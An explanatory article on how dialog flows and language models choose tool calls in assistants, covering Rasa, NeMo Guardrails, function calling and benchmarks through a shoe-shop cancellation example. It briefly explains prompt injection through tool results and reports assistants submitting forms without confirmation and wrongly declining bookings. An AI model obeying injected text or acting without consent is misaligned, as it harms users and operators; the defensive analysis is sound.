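# How dialog flows run external tools and use application state, and the risks when a language model chooses the tool calls

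## What a dialog flow is and what it means to run a step

A dialog flow is a developer's description of how a conversation between a person and a software assistant should proceed. It sets out what the assistant asks, where the conversation branches, and when the assistant does something outside the conversation, such as looking up a booking. The program that follows the description is traditionally called a dialog manager. It receives each message, usually after another component has converted the words into a structured form. It also keeps a record of the conversation and picks the next step.

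The next step is whatever the assistant does after an event, usually a new message from the user. The step may be a sentence sent back to the user, or it may be code that reads or changes another system. If it is code, a badly chosen step can cost somebody money.

### From fixed intents to requests written by a model

*Rasa* (Bocklisch, Faulkner and colleagues, 2017) describes an open-source toolkit of the same name, whose main loop is still a good picture of what a dialog manager does. Suppose a user types "show me chinese restaurants". A language-understanding component assigns the message an intent, which is a label from a fixed set (here `restaurant_search`), and extracts the useful details (the cuisine is Chinese). A tracker stores those details in named slots and logs everything that happens in the conversation. A trained classifier, called the policy, then reads the tracker and picks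 one action from a list that the developer wrote in advance. Rasa executes the action, logs it and runs the policy again. The loop ends when the policy picks "listen", and the assistant waits for the user. In the paper's restaurant demonstration, the policy tends to pick questions about missing details (location, party size, cuisine, price) until every slot has a value, and then it picks the function that runs the search.

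A statistical model was already choosing steps in 2017, but it chose from a closed list of messages and functions, each added by a developer.

Google's Dialogflow, a cloud service for the same job, attaches outside code to the intent itself. By default, a matched intent produces a fixed reply. If the developer turns on a feature called fulfillment, Dialogflow sends the intent and its details to a webhook, a web address where the developer's own service receives requests. Google Cloud's *Fulfillment* gives the example of a customer who wants a haircut on Friday. The developer's service checks its database and returns the text that the customer will see. If the service fails, the customer gets the fixed reply.

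*RV4Chatbot* (Gatti, Mascardi and Ferrando, 2024) divides assistants of this type into three parts: a classifier that recognises the intent, a decision maker that determines the response, and an actuator that produces it. Developers typically hard-code the decision maker, which makes the assistant easier to control than one that generates its own replies but doesn't guarantee that each step is sensible. In the paper's example, a user asks an assistant to place a robot at a certain position on a simulated factory floor. The classifier recognises the request correctly, but another object is already in that position.

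A closed list also takes a lot of work to write. *NeMo Guardrails* (Rebedea, Dinu and colleagues, 2023) calls such assistants rigid because a designer has to define every intent and dialogue state beforehand and keep them up to date. The paper's toolkit, from NVIDIA, keeps the dialog manager and adds a large language model, a system trained on huge amounts of text to generate more of it. Developers write their flows in Colang, a small language that mixes English with Python. An ordinary program called the runtime interprets the flows, calls the language model when needed, and starts actions.

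Colang flows work on canonical forms, which are short standard phrases for what a message means, such as "ask to cancel order". In the example NVIDIA published when it announced the toolkit, "Hi", "Hello!" and "Hey there!" all become "express greeting". Canonical forms resemble intents, but a classifier must pick an intent from a closed set, whereas the language model writes the canonical form itself, guided by the developer's examples, and can produce a phrase that nobody anticipated. If the canonical form matches one of the developer's flows, that flow supplies the next step. Otherwise, the model can generate one. For example, a travel assistant with a flow for bus tickets might generate a similar flow for a user who wants to fly.

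An action, in Colang, is custom code that a flow can run, usually to reach some outside service. The code does not live in the flow. As NVIDIA's *Colang 1.0 Language Syntax* explains, the host application supplies the actions, and a flow invokes one by name with the keyword `execute`. One of the sample applications in *NeMo Guardrails* has an action that sends mathematical questions to the WolframAlpha service and hands the answer to the model, which words the reply. (Rasa's developers used "action" more loosely, so that sending a message also counted as one. The narrower sense is more convenient, because it keeps talking and doing apart.)

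The toolkit takes its name from its guardrails, or rails. A rail is a programmed check or rule, and developers can apply one to a message, a step, a request for a tool or the result that comes back. NVIDIA's *Guardrail Types* lists five places for them:

- input rails, on what the user writes, before the model receives it
- retrieval rails, on documents that the application fetches for the model
- dialog rails, on the course of the conversation
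- execution rails, on tool calls, their arguments and their results
- output rails, on what the model writes, before the user sees it

According to the same page, the most common rails are input and output rails, which check the text going into the model and the text coming out. Only execution rails directly check what the assistant is about to do to another system. The meaning of "execution rail" has changed since 2023, when Rebedea and colleagues used it for any rail that runs custom code, including one that checks facts and one that screens for harmful language.

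On 13 June 2023 OpenAI announced function calling, a more radical design in which the developer need not write a flow at all. The developer describes some functions to the model, and the model can respond with JSON, a standard text format for structured data, that names a function and fills in its arguments. OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gives the example of a user who writes "Email Anya to see if she wants to get coffee next Friday". The model turns this into a call to `send_email`, with a recipient and a body. The developer has described a function that sends email but has not written a branch for coffee invitations, and the model chooses when to call the function based on the conversation.

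The older designs did not disappear. Rasa adopted language models, but for a narrower job. *Task-Oriented Dialogue with In-Context Learning* (Bocklisch, Werkmeister and colleagues, 2024) describes a system in which the model translates the conversation into a small command language, and conventional code then carries out the business logic the same way every time. *ADL* (2025), which presents a rival language for building chatbots, also describes Rasa as strictly following its predefined logic and using the model to understand text. NVIDIA's *Colang Guide* lists function calling as one of several widely adopted ways to let a model trigger actions, along with generating code for a sandbox and writing responses in a fixed template that software can parse. Developers today can choose how much of a conversation to fix in advance and how much to leave to the model, and can reasonably choose differently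 for questions about opening hours than for refunds.

### The model writes a request, and other software runs it

When people say that a model "sent an email" or "cancelled an order", they describe two events that happen in different programs as if they were one.

A tool is a function that reaches a system outside the model, and either a flow or the model can request it. The developer gives the model the tool's name, a description and a schema, which is a formal list of the arguments the tool takes, but not the function's code. To use the tool, the model produces a tool call, a piece of structured text that contains the name and the arguments. The call does nothing outside the model by itself. Anthropic's *How tool use works* says that the model "never runs anything on its own". The application reads the request, runs the matching function with its own database connection or its own access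 to the payment service, and gets back a tool result. It usually puts that result into the model's next input so that the model can continue.

The older systems divide the work in the same way. Rasa's dialog manager starts the function that its policy picked. In Dialogflow, the developer's webhook service carries out the action, and in NeMo Guardrails, the runtime does.

A tool call has no effect if the application discards it, however alarming its contents. If the application runs every call it receives, the model in practice has all the access that the application has. To find out what happened, one has to check what the software executed, because the assistant's text is a poor guide. A model can write "I've cancelled your order" without having requested anything, or request a cancellation and never mention it.

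The application's own code executes most tools, so the developer can add a check between the request and the execution. Anthropic runs a few tools, such as web search and code execution, on its own servers. The model still doesn't run anything itself, but the operation has usually finished by the time the application receives the response, so the developer can't inspect the call beforehand.

A tool call results in an unintended action when it runs and has an effect that neither the user nor the operator (the organisation that provides the assistant) asked for or permitted. The cause can be a plain error or prompt injection, which is text in the model's input that makes it follow someone other than the user or the operator. Such text can arrive in tool results, because a web page or an email that a tool fetches goes into the same input as the user's words, and a stranger may have written it.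 When OpenAI launched function calling, it mentioned a proof-of-concept exploit in which untrusted data from a tool's output instructs the model to perform unintended actions. It advised developers to take information only from trusted tools and to ask the user for confirmation before a step with real-world impact.

Rebedea and colleagues use "prompt injection" more loosely, treating it as the same thing as jailbreaking. But in a jailbreak the user is generally the one trying to get around the model's rules, whereas the user may be the victim of an injected tool result.

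### Three questions about a tool call

Any tool call can be judged on three separate criteria: whether it was the right step to choose, whether it is well formed, and whether it is permitted. A call can meet any two of these and fail the third.

If the model calls `send_email` to email Anya but leaves out the body, it has chosen the right step but written a malformed call. A call is well formed when it names a real tool and its arguments fit the schema. Ordinary software can check this without any information about Anya, and providers can enforce it while the model is writing the call. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes a strict mode that makes calls follow the schema reliably, instead of on a best-effort basis.

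Now suppose the call is complete, but the user knows two people named Anya and the model has filled in the wrong one's address. The call includes the recipient that the schema requires, and the user is allowed to write to either woman. The step is still wrong because it isn't what the user meant, and the schema contains no information about what the user meant. Choosing a step, in this sense, also includes choosing its arguments.

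Permission depends on other facts. Among the tools a developer might offer a model, OpenAI lists one that accesses account details for a given user ID. If someone enters a stranger's ID and asks for the details, the model can choose the right tool and write a correct call, just as the person requested, and the application should still refuse. Authorization is the decision whether this user may perform this operation on this object. To make it, the application has to know who has signed in and whose account it is, and it should not take either fact from the conversation, where anyone can claim anything. The operator's own rules also affect permission. On the factory floor in *RV4Chatbot*, the user may add robots, but not at an occupied position.

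### An order for shoes

An online shop has a support assistant with three tools. `get_order` looks up an order, `cancel_order` cancels one, and `issue_refund` returns money to the customer. A signed-in customer with two open orders, both for shoes, writes, "Cancel the shoes."

Her message could mean either order or both. The assistant should describe the two orders well enough for her to tell them apart and ask which she wants to cancel, and neither order should change until she answers. The shop's software should then cancel what she picked and change nothing else. It should issue a refund only if the shop's rules provide for one, and then only once and for the right amount. The assistant should tell her that something is done only after the software has done it.

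## How the next step is chosen

When the customer writes "Cancel the shoes", a developer may have already defined the next step, or the language model may have to choose it. Many current systems combine the two approaches but differ in which takes priority.

### NeMo Guardrails: a matching flow first, then the model

NVIDIA's *Colang Architecture Guide* describes three stages in handling a message. The runtime obtains a canonical form for the message, finds and executes the next steps, and then generates the reply. Each stage can involve one or more calls to the model.

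In the first stage, the runtime searches the developer's sample messages, each paired with its canonical form, for the five closest in meaning to the new message. This is a vector search, which represents each text as a list of numbers and compares the lists. The runtime puts the five samples into a prompt with general instructions, a sample conversation and the conversation so far, and the model writes a canonical form for the latest message. For "Cancel the shoes" it should write "ask to cancel order".

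The runtime then looks for a flow that continues from that phrase. The shop's flow might look like this:

```
define flow cancel order
  user ask to cancel order
  bot ask which order
  user choose order
  # Extract the number of the order the user chose.
  $order_id = ...
  $cancelled = execute cancel_order(order_id=$order_id)
  if $cancelled
    bot confirm cancellation
  else
    bot explain order was not cancelled
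```

A `user` line waits for a message with the meaning it names, and a `bot` line produces one. After each message or action, the runtime looks for another step and stops when none are left. So once the customer has picked an order, the runtime calls `cancel_order`, waits for the result, follows the matching branch and replies.

This flow guarantees that the assistant asks before it cancels an order, but not that it cancels the right one. The runtime has the model replace the three dots with a value, guided by the comment above them, so the model still writes the most important argument, which identifies the order.

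Suppose the customer writes "Send them to my office instead." The model might turn this into "ask to change delivery address", but the shop has no flow for that. NeMo Guardrails has a built-in fallback flow that accepts any user message and asks the model for the next step. Its priority is 0.9 and the default is 1, so it applies only when no ordinary flow has a next step. Before it asks the model, the runtime finds the developer's five most relevant flows and adds them to the prompt.

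With the cancellation flow as a pattern, the model might come up with these steps over the next few turns:

```
bot ask which order
user choose order
execute change_delivery_address
bot confirm new address
```

The first step is sensible. The third names an action the shop doesn't have. It would be worse if the model predicted `execute cancel_order`, which does exist and appears at this point in the retrieved example. According to NVIDIA, the next step can be a message or an action whether it comes from a flow or from the model, so a wrong prediction can run the wrong action as well as produce an odd reply.

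Even when a flow matches, the model still influences the next step, because the match depends on a phrase that the model wrote. If the model labels "Cancel the shoes" as "ask to return order", the runtime will follow the returns flow exactly.

In 2023 Rebedea and colleagues put the cost and delay of three model calls in a row at about three times those of an ordinary reply, since each call needs the output of the one before. NVIDIA's *Guardrails Process* describes two ways to reduce the number of calls. With the `embeddings_only` setting, the runtime uses the canonical form of the closest sample instead of asking the model for one. In the single-call variant, the runtime retrieves examples for all three stages, and the model predicts the canonical form, the next step and the message together. A matching flow still overrides the model's next step. The runtime then discards the model's message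 too, and either uses a predefined message or makes one more call to get a new one.

### What passthrough mode changes

Since version 0.17.0, NeMo Guardrails has also supported tools that the model calls directly. NVIDIA's *Tools Integration with the NeMo Guardrails Library* recommends a setting called passthrough for them because the toolkit's internal tasks don't need tools and might produce errors if tools were available.

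The guide doesn't list the stages that passthrough turns off. Its sample configuration checks the user's message and the assistant's reply, and contains no flows. The *Guardrails Process* page explains that messages go through the dialog stage only if the developer has defined at least one type of user message. NVIDIA's sample defines none, so no canonical form or flow helps choose the next step. The model picks the tools, and the tools' results return to the model without passing through the input check.

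A developer could adopt the toolkit for its flows, copy the tools example, and not notice that the model now chooses every tool.

### Rasa Maestro: ordinary code first

Maestro, a framework from Rasa, consults the model later. A developer divides the assistant's work into skills, which can contain written instructions, an ordered block of steps, or both. Rasa describes the following loop for each turn:

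1. Ordinary code runs every step that doesn't need the model, such as executing a tool from an ordered block or skipping a question whose answer is already known. It also narrows down the skills and tools that the model may choose from.
2. The framework builds a prompt from the instructions, tools and stored values that apply at this moment.
3. The model responds.
4. If the response is a tool call, the framework executes it, stores any new values, and goes back to the first step.
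5. Otherwise the user gets the response, and the assistant waits.

One message can set off several rounds. If the shop put its cancellation procedure in an ordered block, the framework could run `cancel_order` once it had the order number, without calling the model again. In NeMo Guardrails, by contrast, the model normally interprets each message before the runtime looks for a flow.

After the model has searched the company's knowledge base, Maestro limits it for the rest of that turn to switching skills, searching again or saying that it can't help. If a confirmation is pending, the model can also resolve that. Where a knowledge base exists, the model has to search it before it gets the option of saying that it can't help.

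The model still chooses which skill a request belongs to. In both frameworks, then, if the model misinterprets the request at the start, reliable code can run the wrong steps.

### Should the model order the operations?

The case for fixed procedures comes partly from people who sell them, such as Nichol (2025), who wrote *Process Calling* for Rasa, whose product works the way he recommends. His example is a customer who says "You messed up my order." She might mean that it is late, incomplete, damaged or disappointing, and a company will usually have a procedure for each. If items are missing, the assistant has to find the order, check whether it went out in several shipments, and check whether any are still on the way. If all the shipments have arrived, it has to find out whether a neighbour took a parcel or an item was out of stock. If an item was out of stock, it has to ask whether the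 customer wants a refund or will wait a week.

A developer could give the model a tool for each lookup and let it call them in a loop. This is often called a ReAct loop, after a method in which the model alternates between written reasoning and tool calls. The developer could also paste the whole procedure into the prompt. Nichol calls both approaches "prompt and pray". He complains that nobody can tell from the program why the model called one function instead of another, or be sure what will have happened before a given call.

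In process calling, the model starts a process that stays active over several turns. The process runs the lookups in order, follows the branches, and shares its variables with the model. When the process needs something from the customer, the model asks for it in suitable words. The process ends when the work is complete or the customer moves on. In this scheme, an ordinary tool call is a process with one step.

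Nichol admits that someone must first write the process in a formal language, though he expects code generation to make that easy. He also claims savings of up to 80% in tokens (the units of text providers charge for) and responses up to eight times faster, but gives no measurements for either. The argument about debugging is more convincing, since a developer can inspect a process to see which step it had reached.

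*LLM-as-Code* (2026) takes the objection further. A language model samples its output from a probability distribution, so when it picks the next operation, it samples the program's control flow as well. The paper treats this as a structural fault that a more capable model wouldn't fix, because sampling can't guarantee that a loop runs exactly as specified. The paper is right that sampling can't provide this guarantee. But if a model still interprets the request, moving the later steps into code reduces the problem without eliminating it. For many jobs, a shop would also accept a very low error rate instead of a guarantee.

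The case for letting the model choose is that customers don't follow procedures. Someone might write, "Cancel the shoes unless they've shipped, and if they have, send me the tracking number." A model with tools for looking up and cancelling orders can combine them to handle this request, whereas a flow designer would have had to think of the combination beforehand. Joshi, Liu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Controllable and Reliable Knowledge-Intensive Task-Oriented Conversational Agents with Declarative Genie Worksheets* that the number of possible paths grows exponentially if developers write out every turn. They also note that users change their minds halfway through and ask questions while giving instructions.

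This is a stronger objection to scripts for whole conversations than to Nichol's processes, which specify the information and the business rules but leave the conversation to the model. The order of the operations is still in dispute.

Some evidence suggests that choosing steps flexibly helps when tools fail. In *Self-Healing Agentic Orchestrators for Reliable Tool-Augmented Large Language Model Systems* (2026), a static workflow completed 70.1% of tasks in a controlled test with injected faults, while a ReAct-style strategy completed 94.1%. However, simply retrying completed 94.5%, so a fixed flow with decent error handling may be at little disadvantage. The test also used deterministic tools and fixed fault schedules, and the paper separately reports its runs in which a live model chose the tools.

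*Deterministic vs. LLM-Controlled Orchestration for COBOL-to-Python Modernization* (2026) compared a fixed pipeline with a language model for directing the translation of old programs, a task that involves no conversation. The fixed pipeline gave more accurate translations on average and better worst-case results. Repeated runs more often yielded a program that ran and passed its tests when the model directed the work. The two approaches performed about equally with a single final translation per program.

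### Early tests of flows

The first results for NeMo Guardrails are old, but they show where the procedure can break down. Rebedea and colleagues tested the toolkit in 2023 on 231 banking messages spread over 77 intents. They made each intent a canonical form, wrote simple flows, and counted how often the toolkit produced the right canonical form and the right next step. With OpenAI's text-davinci-003, it got 77% of the canonical forms and 83% of the next steps right. With gpt-3.5-turbo, it got only 38% and 45% right, because that model varied the wording of canonical forms too much. When the researchers also accepted phrases similar to the developer's, both gpt-3.5-turbo figures rose to 73%.

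The number of stored samples also mattered. With only one per canonical form, text-davinci-003's scores fell to 50% and 63%. Because the flows were so simple, these results measure how often the toolkit found the right response, but give little evidence of how it would handle several actions in a row.

In 2024, Joshi and colleagues tried a longer procedure, booking a restaurant. They wrote two NeMo programs that had to collect the restaurant, date, time and number of people, then ask for confirmation. One asked for the four details in a fixed order. The other first extracted whatever the user had already mentioned, then looped until nothing was missing. The researchers ran each program ten times on each of four opening messages, using GPT-4 Turbo, and counted a run as successful if the assistant went on to ask for at least one more detail.

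| What the opening message contained | Fixed order | Loop over missing details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Only a wish to book a restaurant | 10/10 | 10/10 |
| The restaurant's name | 3/10 | 7/10 |
| The restaurant's name, the time and the date | 0/10 | 0/10 |
| The time and the date | 3/10 | 0/10 |

In the failed runs, the model typically replied that it couldn't make real-time bookings and suggested contacting the restaurant. The message may have received an unexpected canonical form, so that no flow matched and the model wrote its own reply, but the researchers don't trace the cause.

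This test alone is not a fair basis for judging the toolkit, because the researchers were promoting a rival system and wrote both programs themselves. Their fixed-order program contained only one sample booking request, and the banking test had already shown how much that hurts performance. Even so, if a flow was built for a vague opening message, it is worth testing with a customer who supplies three details at once.

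In Genie, the developer fills in a worksheet instead of drawing dialog paths. The worksheet lists the details required, when each is relevant, and the actions that follow. The model translates what the user says into updates to the worksheet. Ordinary code then picks the next step, which is often to ask for the first missing detail. In a study with 62 people, users reached their goal in 82.8% of conversations with Genie, compared with 21.8% when GPT-4 Turbo chose the function calls. The gap was narrowest for restaurant bookings (91.6% against 54.5%) and widest for submitting university support tickets (80.0% against 0.0%).

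The function-calling assistants sometimes submitted forms too early or without asking for confirmation. The differences are large, but the samples were small, the researchers scored the conversations by hand, and the model dates from April 2024.

Shayanfar, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *CoDial*, made a closer comparison within one system. CoDial uses a model to translate a diagram of a dialog flow into a Colang program. The main test used STAR, a collection of conversations in which a person played the assistant and followed a written flow. The researchers scored how well the system's actions matched that person's using F1, which penalises both wrong and missing actions and has a maximum of 100. CoDial scored 58.5 when the generated program picked the next action and GPT-4o-mini was used only where the program produced none. The score fell to 47.4 when GPT-4o-mini picked every action from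 a simplified flow in its prompt.

So the same model did better with the flow in code than with the flow in its prompt. The quality of the code mattered even more. When a model wrote the Colang from the language's documentation, without instructions on how to structure it, the score was 36.6, well below the score with no flow program. Tool use was still unreliable with flow code. Only 74.9% of CoDial's calls to outside services were correct, though disagreement with the human isn't always an error, since the people playing the assistant were sometimes inconsistent. CoDial also follows one flow at a time, and it did worse when a user wanted, say, a taxi and a restaurant in the same conversation.

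### τ-bench and repeated success

Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, introduced a more direct way to judge an assistant that changes orders than measuring its agreement with a transcript. One language model plays a customer, following hidden instructions, and the assistant under test has tools and a written company policy. When the conversation ends, a program compares the database with the correct final state. *Counsel* (2026) explains that the grading also covers whether the assistant gave the customer required information, such as a price. The original release has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks, according to systems-analysis.ru's *Τ bench*. In 2024 even GPT-4o with function calling solved fewer than half of the tasks in *τ-BENCH*.

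Yao and colleagues also proposed a measure of consistency, pass^k, the probability that an assistant succeeds in all of k attempts at the same task. Suppose it attempts a task n times and succeeds c times. The estimate is the number of ways to choose k successes, divided by the number of ways to choose any k attempts:

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

The benchmark then averages this estimate over all tasks. If an assistant succeeds in 6 of 8 attempts at a task, pass^1 is 6/8, or 0.75. For pass^4, there are 15 ways to choose four of the six successes and 70 ways to choose four of the eight attempts, so the estimated chance that four attempts all succeed is 15/70, or about 0.21.

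The measure also distinguishes between assistants with the same average success rate. An assistant that always solves three quarters of the tasks and never solves the rest has a pass^1 and a pass^4 of 0.75, and its developer knows which requests to send to a human.

Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Tool Interface Design*, used τ-bench's retail tasks to test Thinker, a framework from Meta. Thinker closely resembles Nichol's process calling. The model leads the conversation, but some of its tools are state machines, which are programs that record the stage a procedure has reached and allow only certain moves from there. The model can start a state machine, supply details and pass on the customer's answers. When the model calls one to change an order, the first call only validates the request, and the state machine makes the change after the customer has agreed.

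With GPT-4o, the average success rate over five runs rose from 68.3% to 82.6%. With Llama 3.1 405B, an open model from Meta, it rose from 49.6% to 81.9%. Thinker contains other improvements besides the state machines, so the researchers added the improvements one at a time to measure the effect of each. The state machines added 15.6 percentage points with Llama and 8.6 with GPT-4o. A set of tools that use a model to search for products and orders added 10.3 points with Llama and almost none with GPT-4o. The order of the additions may have affected these gains, and the average success rate doesn't measure consistency as pass^4 does.

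Some τ-bench tasks are faulty. Wu and colleagues corrected a number of the retail tasks and improved the simulated customer before comparing anything, and they applied the same changes to the baseline. Even then, many of the remaining errors came from the simulated customer. The airline tasks seem worse. Princeton HAL's *Benchmark* counts 24 of the original 50 with known problems, such as wrong answer keys. A difference of a few points on this benchmark therefore doesn't mean much.

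### Results from 2026

The best recent comparison is *PolicyGuide* (Kang, Yu and Hwang, 2026), which used τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench that adds telephone support, where some steps happen on the customer's own device. The baseline was GPT 5.4 in a ReAct loop, with the company's policy in its prompt and a free choice of tools. In the guided version, a model had converted each policy into a graph of required steps before the test. After each customer message, a second copy of GPT 5.4 went through the graph from the last recorded position, stopped at the first step the conversation hadn't yet satisfied, and gave the assistant instructions. Ordinary code stored the position between turns.

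Each assistant attempted every task four times, so pass^4 here is the share of tasks that it solved on all four attempts.

| Domain | Tasks | Share of policy requirements that prescribe an order | pass^4, free choice | pass^4, guided |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 50 | 4.7% | 0.460 | 0.620 |
| Retail | 114 | 3.6% | 0.596 | 0.614 |
| Telecom | 114 | 54.0% | 0.193 | 0.614 |

The average rose from 0.42 to 0.62, mostly because of telecom. One would expect a flow to help there, since troubleshooting a phone line involves a long series of steps to diagnose a fault, tell the customer what to try and check whether it worked. The retail gain was not statistically significant.

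Airline policies rarely prescribe an order, yet guidance helped there too, perhaps because much of the benefit came from catching bad calls. Kang and colleagues also tested PolicyGuard, their earlier system, which checks a call only when the assistant is about to change something. It reached 0.580 on airline tasks, three quarters of the way to the guided score. On telecom tasks it reached only 0.202, presumably because an assistant can mishandle a diagnosis without attempting a change that would trigger the check.

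The evidence so far suggests that a developer can't save the expense of a second model by putting the graph in the assistant's prompt. When Kang and colleagues tried this on tasks that required a change to the database, the assistant did no better than with free choice in any domain. On a smaller set of 40 retail tasks, its overall pass^4 dropped from 0.575 to 0.350. This supports Nichol's doubts about long procedures in prompts, and it comes from researchers with a different product to defend. Keeping the second model but replacing the graph with the plain policy text also lost much of the benefit. On 40 telecom tasks, pass^4 was 0.350 with the text and 0.675 with the graph.

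The researchers also compared PolicyGuide with FlowAgent, an existing system that puts the workflow in the assistant's prompt and adds some controls in code. They converted the same graph into FlowAgent's format and ran it on those 40 telecom tasks, where it scored 0.350, against 0.250 for free choice. How much a workflow helps evidently depends on what keeps track of it.

An assistant can leave the database in the correct final state without following a careful procedure. For the 40 telecom tasks, two of the researchers wrote rules for the order of events, such as diagnosing a fault before trying to fix it, and applied them to all 160 runs. The guided assistant reached the right result and followed every applicable rule in 56.2% of runs, compared with 17.5% for the assistant that chose freely.

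These results may not generalise far, because the customers were simulated and the researchers were evaluating their own system. The guidance also cost about $0.40 per conversation, which may be more than a shop wants to spend on a simple question. A better model may need less guidance. On the airline tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored 0.720 without it and 0.780 with it. PolicyGuide's advice also comes from a second model, and the assistant can ignore it, so it offers less certainty than a flow in which ordinary code performs each step.

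The retail row is the relevant one for the shoe shop, whose cancellation procedure is short. On work of that kind, GPT 5.4 did about as well choosing its own steps as it did when guided through the workflow. But it failed at least one of four attempts on roughly 40% of the retail tasks, and guidance barely reduced that share.

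## What a step reads: conversation history, application variables and the environment

When the shop's customer writes "Cancel the shoes", her words alone don't identify an order. Whether a flow or a model picks the next step, it also needs her earlier messages and the data the application has stored about her. Some systems also need to use what a camera or a screen shows. These inputs come from different sources and can be wrong in different ways.

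### Conversation history

A language model retains nothing between calls, so the application stores the conversation and resends some or all of it each time. NeMo Guardrails stores it as a list of events, which includes the words exchanged, the canonical form of each message, and the start and end of each action. A Python action can get the whole list through the `events` parameter, according to NVIDIA's *Action Parameters Reference*.

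The part that goes to the model has to fit in its context window, the most text it can take in at once. Even in a short support chat, tool results can be very large. Shao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Tool-Mediated Interaction Failures in Agentic GUI Software*, examined 40 open-source assistants that operate screens and found overflow errors in 48% of them. One assistant converted entire web pages to text and could add over 530,000 tokens to a prompt with a limit of 128,000. Another kept 20 high-resolution screenshots. Neither checked the size beforehand, so the error appeared only when the application called the model.

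An application can avoid the error by dropping the oldest messages. If the shop keeps only the last ten and the customer wrote "Whatever happens, keep the black pair" twelve messages ago, the model no longer receives that instruction. *Pull* (2026), which proposes another way to manage history, points out that truncation permanently loses exact details.

The application can instead have a model summarise the older messages. Even a fair summary, such as "The customer wants to cancel some shoes", leaves out the order number and the exception. *MT-OSC* (2026) also warns that summaries can omit essential context. Both papers promote alternatives, but the problem is real enough that order numbers, amounts and the customer's consent belong in the application's own records, where a summary can't alter them.

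Keeping the whole conversation doesn't guarantee that the model will use it well. *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025) tested 15 models on six kinds of task in simulated conversations and found that they performed 39% worse on average over several turns than in a single turn. The models often made an assumption early on, relied on it too heavily and didn't recover. These models are old now, but newer ones still face requests that the conversation leaves unclear.

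Suppose the customer asks about order 1041, the black pair, and then about order 1057, the brown pair. She then writes, "Has the other one shipped?" The assistant says that it has, and she replies, "OK, cancel it." "The other one" was probably the black pair. "It" could also mean the black pair, or she may want to cancel the brown pair because the black one is already on its way. Even the full conversation history doesn't show which order she wants to cancel, so the assistant should ask.

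### Application variables

Variables store information the application must keep exactly, such as who has signed in, which order the customer selected and whether the customer has confirmed. In Colang, variable names begin with a dollar sign, and a flow can branch on their values. An example in NVIDIA's *Colang Language Syntax Guide* checks `$user_auth` and, if it isn't set, has the assistant say that authentication is required. Ordinary code evaluates the condition, so the model can't bypass it.

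A flow can pass a variable to a Python action as an ordinary argument, as the shop's flow does with `order_id`. The action can also declare a parameter called `context`, which the runtime fills with a dictionary of the current variables. The shop's action might use both:

```python
@action(is_system_action=True)
async def cancel_order(order_id: str, context: Optional[dict] = None):
    customer_id = context["customer_id"]
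    return await shop.cancel(order_id, customer_id)
```

If the customer ID is missing, the third line raises an error and nothing gets cancelled. This check is useful because variables can be missing for reasons unrelated to the customer. For example, if the developer moves the actions to a separate server, NVIDIA's runtime no longer gives ordinary actions the `context` parameter. The `is_system_action` setting in the first line keeps this action local. An action that skipped its ownership check whenever the context was absent could work in testing but let anyone cancel anything after the move.

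Some variables also exist only after a certain stage has run. For example, `user_intent` holds the canonical form once the runtime has generated it. In the passthrough setup from NVIDIA's tools guide, the runtime doesn't generate a canonical form, so an action that looks for `user_intent` should find nothing.

A variable's name doesn't show where its value came from. The application may set `$customer_id` from the login while the model fills in `$order_id` from the conversation, and the action reads both from the same dictionary. The shop therefore has to make sure no flow lets the model write `$customer_id`.

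When the model does fill in a variable, Colang 2.0 puts the developer's instruction after the three dots instead of in a comment above them, as in `$order_id = ..."Return the order number the user chose."` NVIDIA's *Extract User-provided Values* recommends specifying the format and what to return if the information is missing. One of its examples returns "friend" when the user hasn't given a name. That is fine for a greeting, but a plausible default order number might match someone's real order. The shop should instead tell the model to return an empty value and have the flow ask the customer again.

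Developers can also control which variables the model sees. In watsonx Orchestrate, IBM's platform for building assistants, the model has no access to them by default. According to IBM's *Sending context to conversations*, the runtime puts a variable's value into the prompt only if the developer turns on access, lists the variable, and refers to it by name in the assistant's instructions or descriptions. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference* describes similar choices for an action's output, which a developer can store in a variable, make available to the model, or allow the model to show to customers. With controls like these, the shop can use a customer's internal ID in its own code without showing it to the model.

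Who can set a variable matters even more. IBM's platform accepts values in a token, which the server of the company running the chat signs when it authenticates the chat. The browser can't alter these values, and tools and later requests can't overwrite them. Other values travel with each message, and the web page can add or change them just before sending. Since the page runs on the customer's computer, the customer can change them too. If the same variable arrives both ways, the platform uses the token's value. IBM recommends the token for user IDs, roles and permission levels.

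The customer's identity has to come from a session like this, not from the conversation. Suppose someone writes, "I'm Dana Reyes, customer 48213. Please cancel my last order." If `cancel_order` has an argument for the customer ID, the model will probably fill in 48213. It can't distinguish Dana from someone who has found one of her invoices. The tool should take only an order number, and the shop's code should add the signed-in customer's ID, so that the ID in the message isn't used.

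IBM's example human resources assistant is less strict. It puts the employee's details in the prompt and tells the model to pass them on exactly as provided. The model will usually do so, but it might copy the wrong email address if the conversation also mentions a colleague's. IBM's runtime can fill a Python tool's arguments directly from the variables, which is safer.

### Gestures, speech and silence

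Environment state is whatever the assistant observes besides text. Colang 1.0 was designed mainly for text, and according to NVIDIA it had no explicit object for the state of a continuing interaction. Colang 2.0, which is still in beta, adds one and better supports speech, gestures and several things happening at once. Both versions represent interactions as a stream of events, so a gesture can start a branch of a flow just as a message can.

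In NVIDIA's *Multimodal Rails*, an animated character returns a greeting whether the user says "hi" or waves. A shop with a talking kiosk could accept agreement in the same way:

```
flow user agreed
  user said "yes"
    or user gestured "Thumbs up"
```

Software outside Colang has to recognise the gesture in the camera's images and send the Colang runtime an event called `GestureUserActionFinished` with a label. If that software mistakes a stretch for a thumbs up, the runtime gets the same event that a real thumbs up would produce. A mistaken greeting from a kiosk is harmless, but the kiosk shouldn't cancel an order on the basis of this event.

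Speech takes time, so one utterance produces several events. NVIDIA's *Working with Actions* describes an event when the user starts talking, updates with a provisional transcript, and an event with the final transcript. A flow should wait for the final transcript before it does anything consequential, since "Cancel the black pair" may continue with "no, sorry, the brown pair". Silence can also be an input. In NVIDIA's *Interaction Loop*, a flow waits for a greeting, a goodbye, another message or 12 seconds of silence, and responds to whichever comes first. If it is silence, the assistant offers help.

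Colang 2.0 can run flows and actions in parallel, so the character can talk and wave at the same time while another flow listens for a reply. When several actions are running, a flow can easily react to the wrong event. It can wait for one particular action to finish or for any action of that type. If the shop is cancelling two orders and the flow waits for any cancellation to finish, the assistant may announce that the black pair is cancelled when the shop has cancelled only the brown pair.

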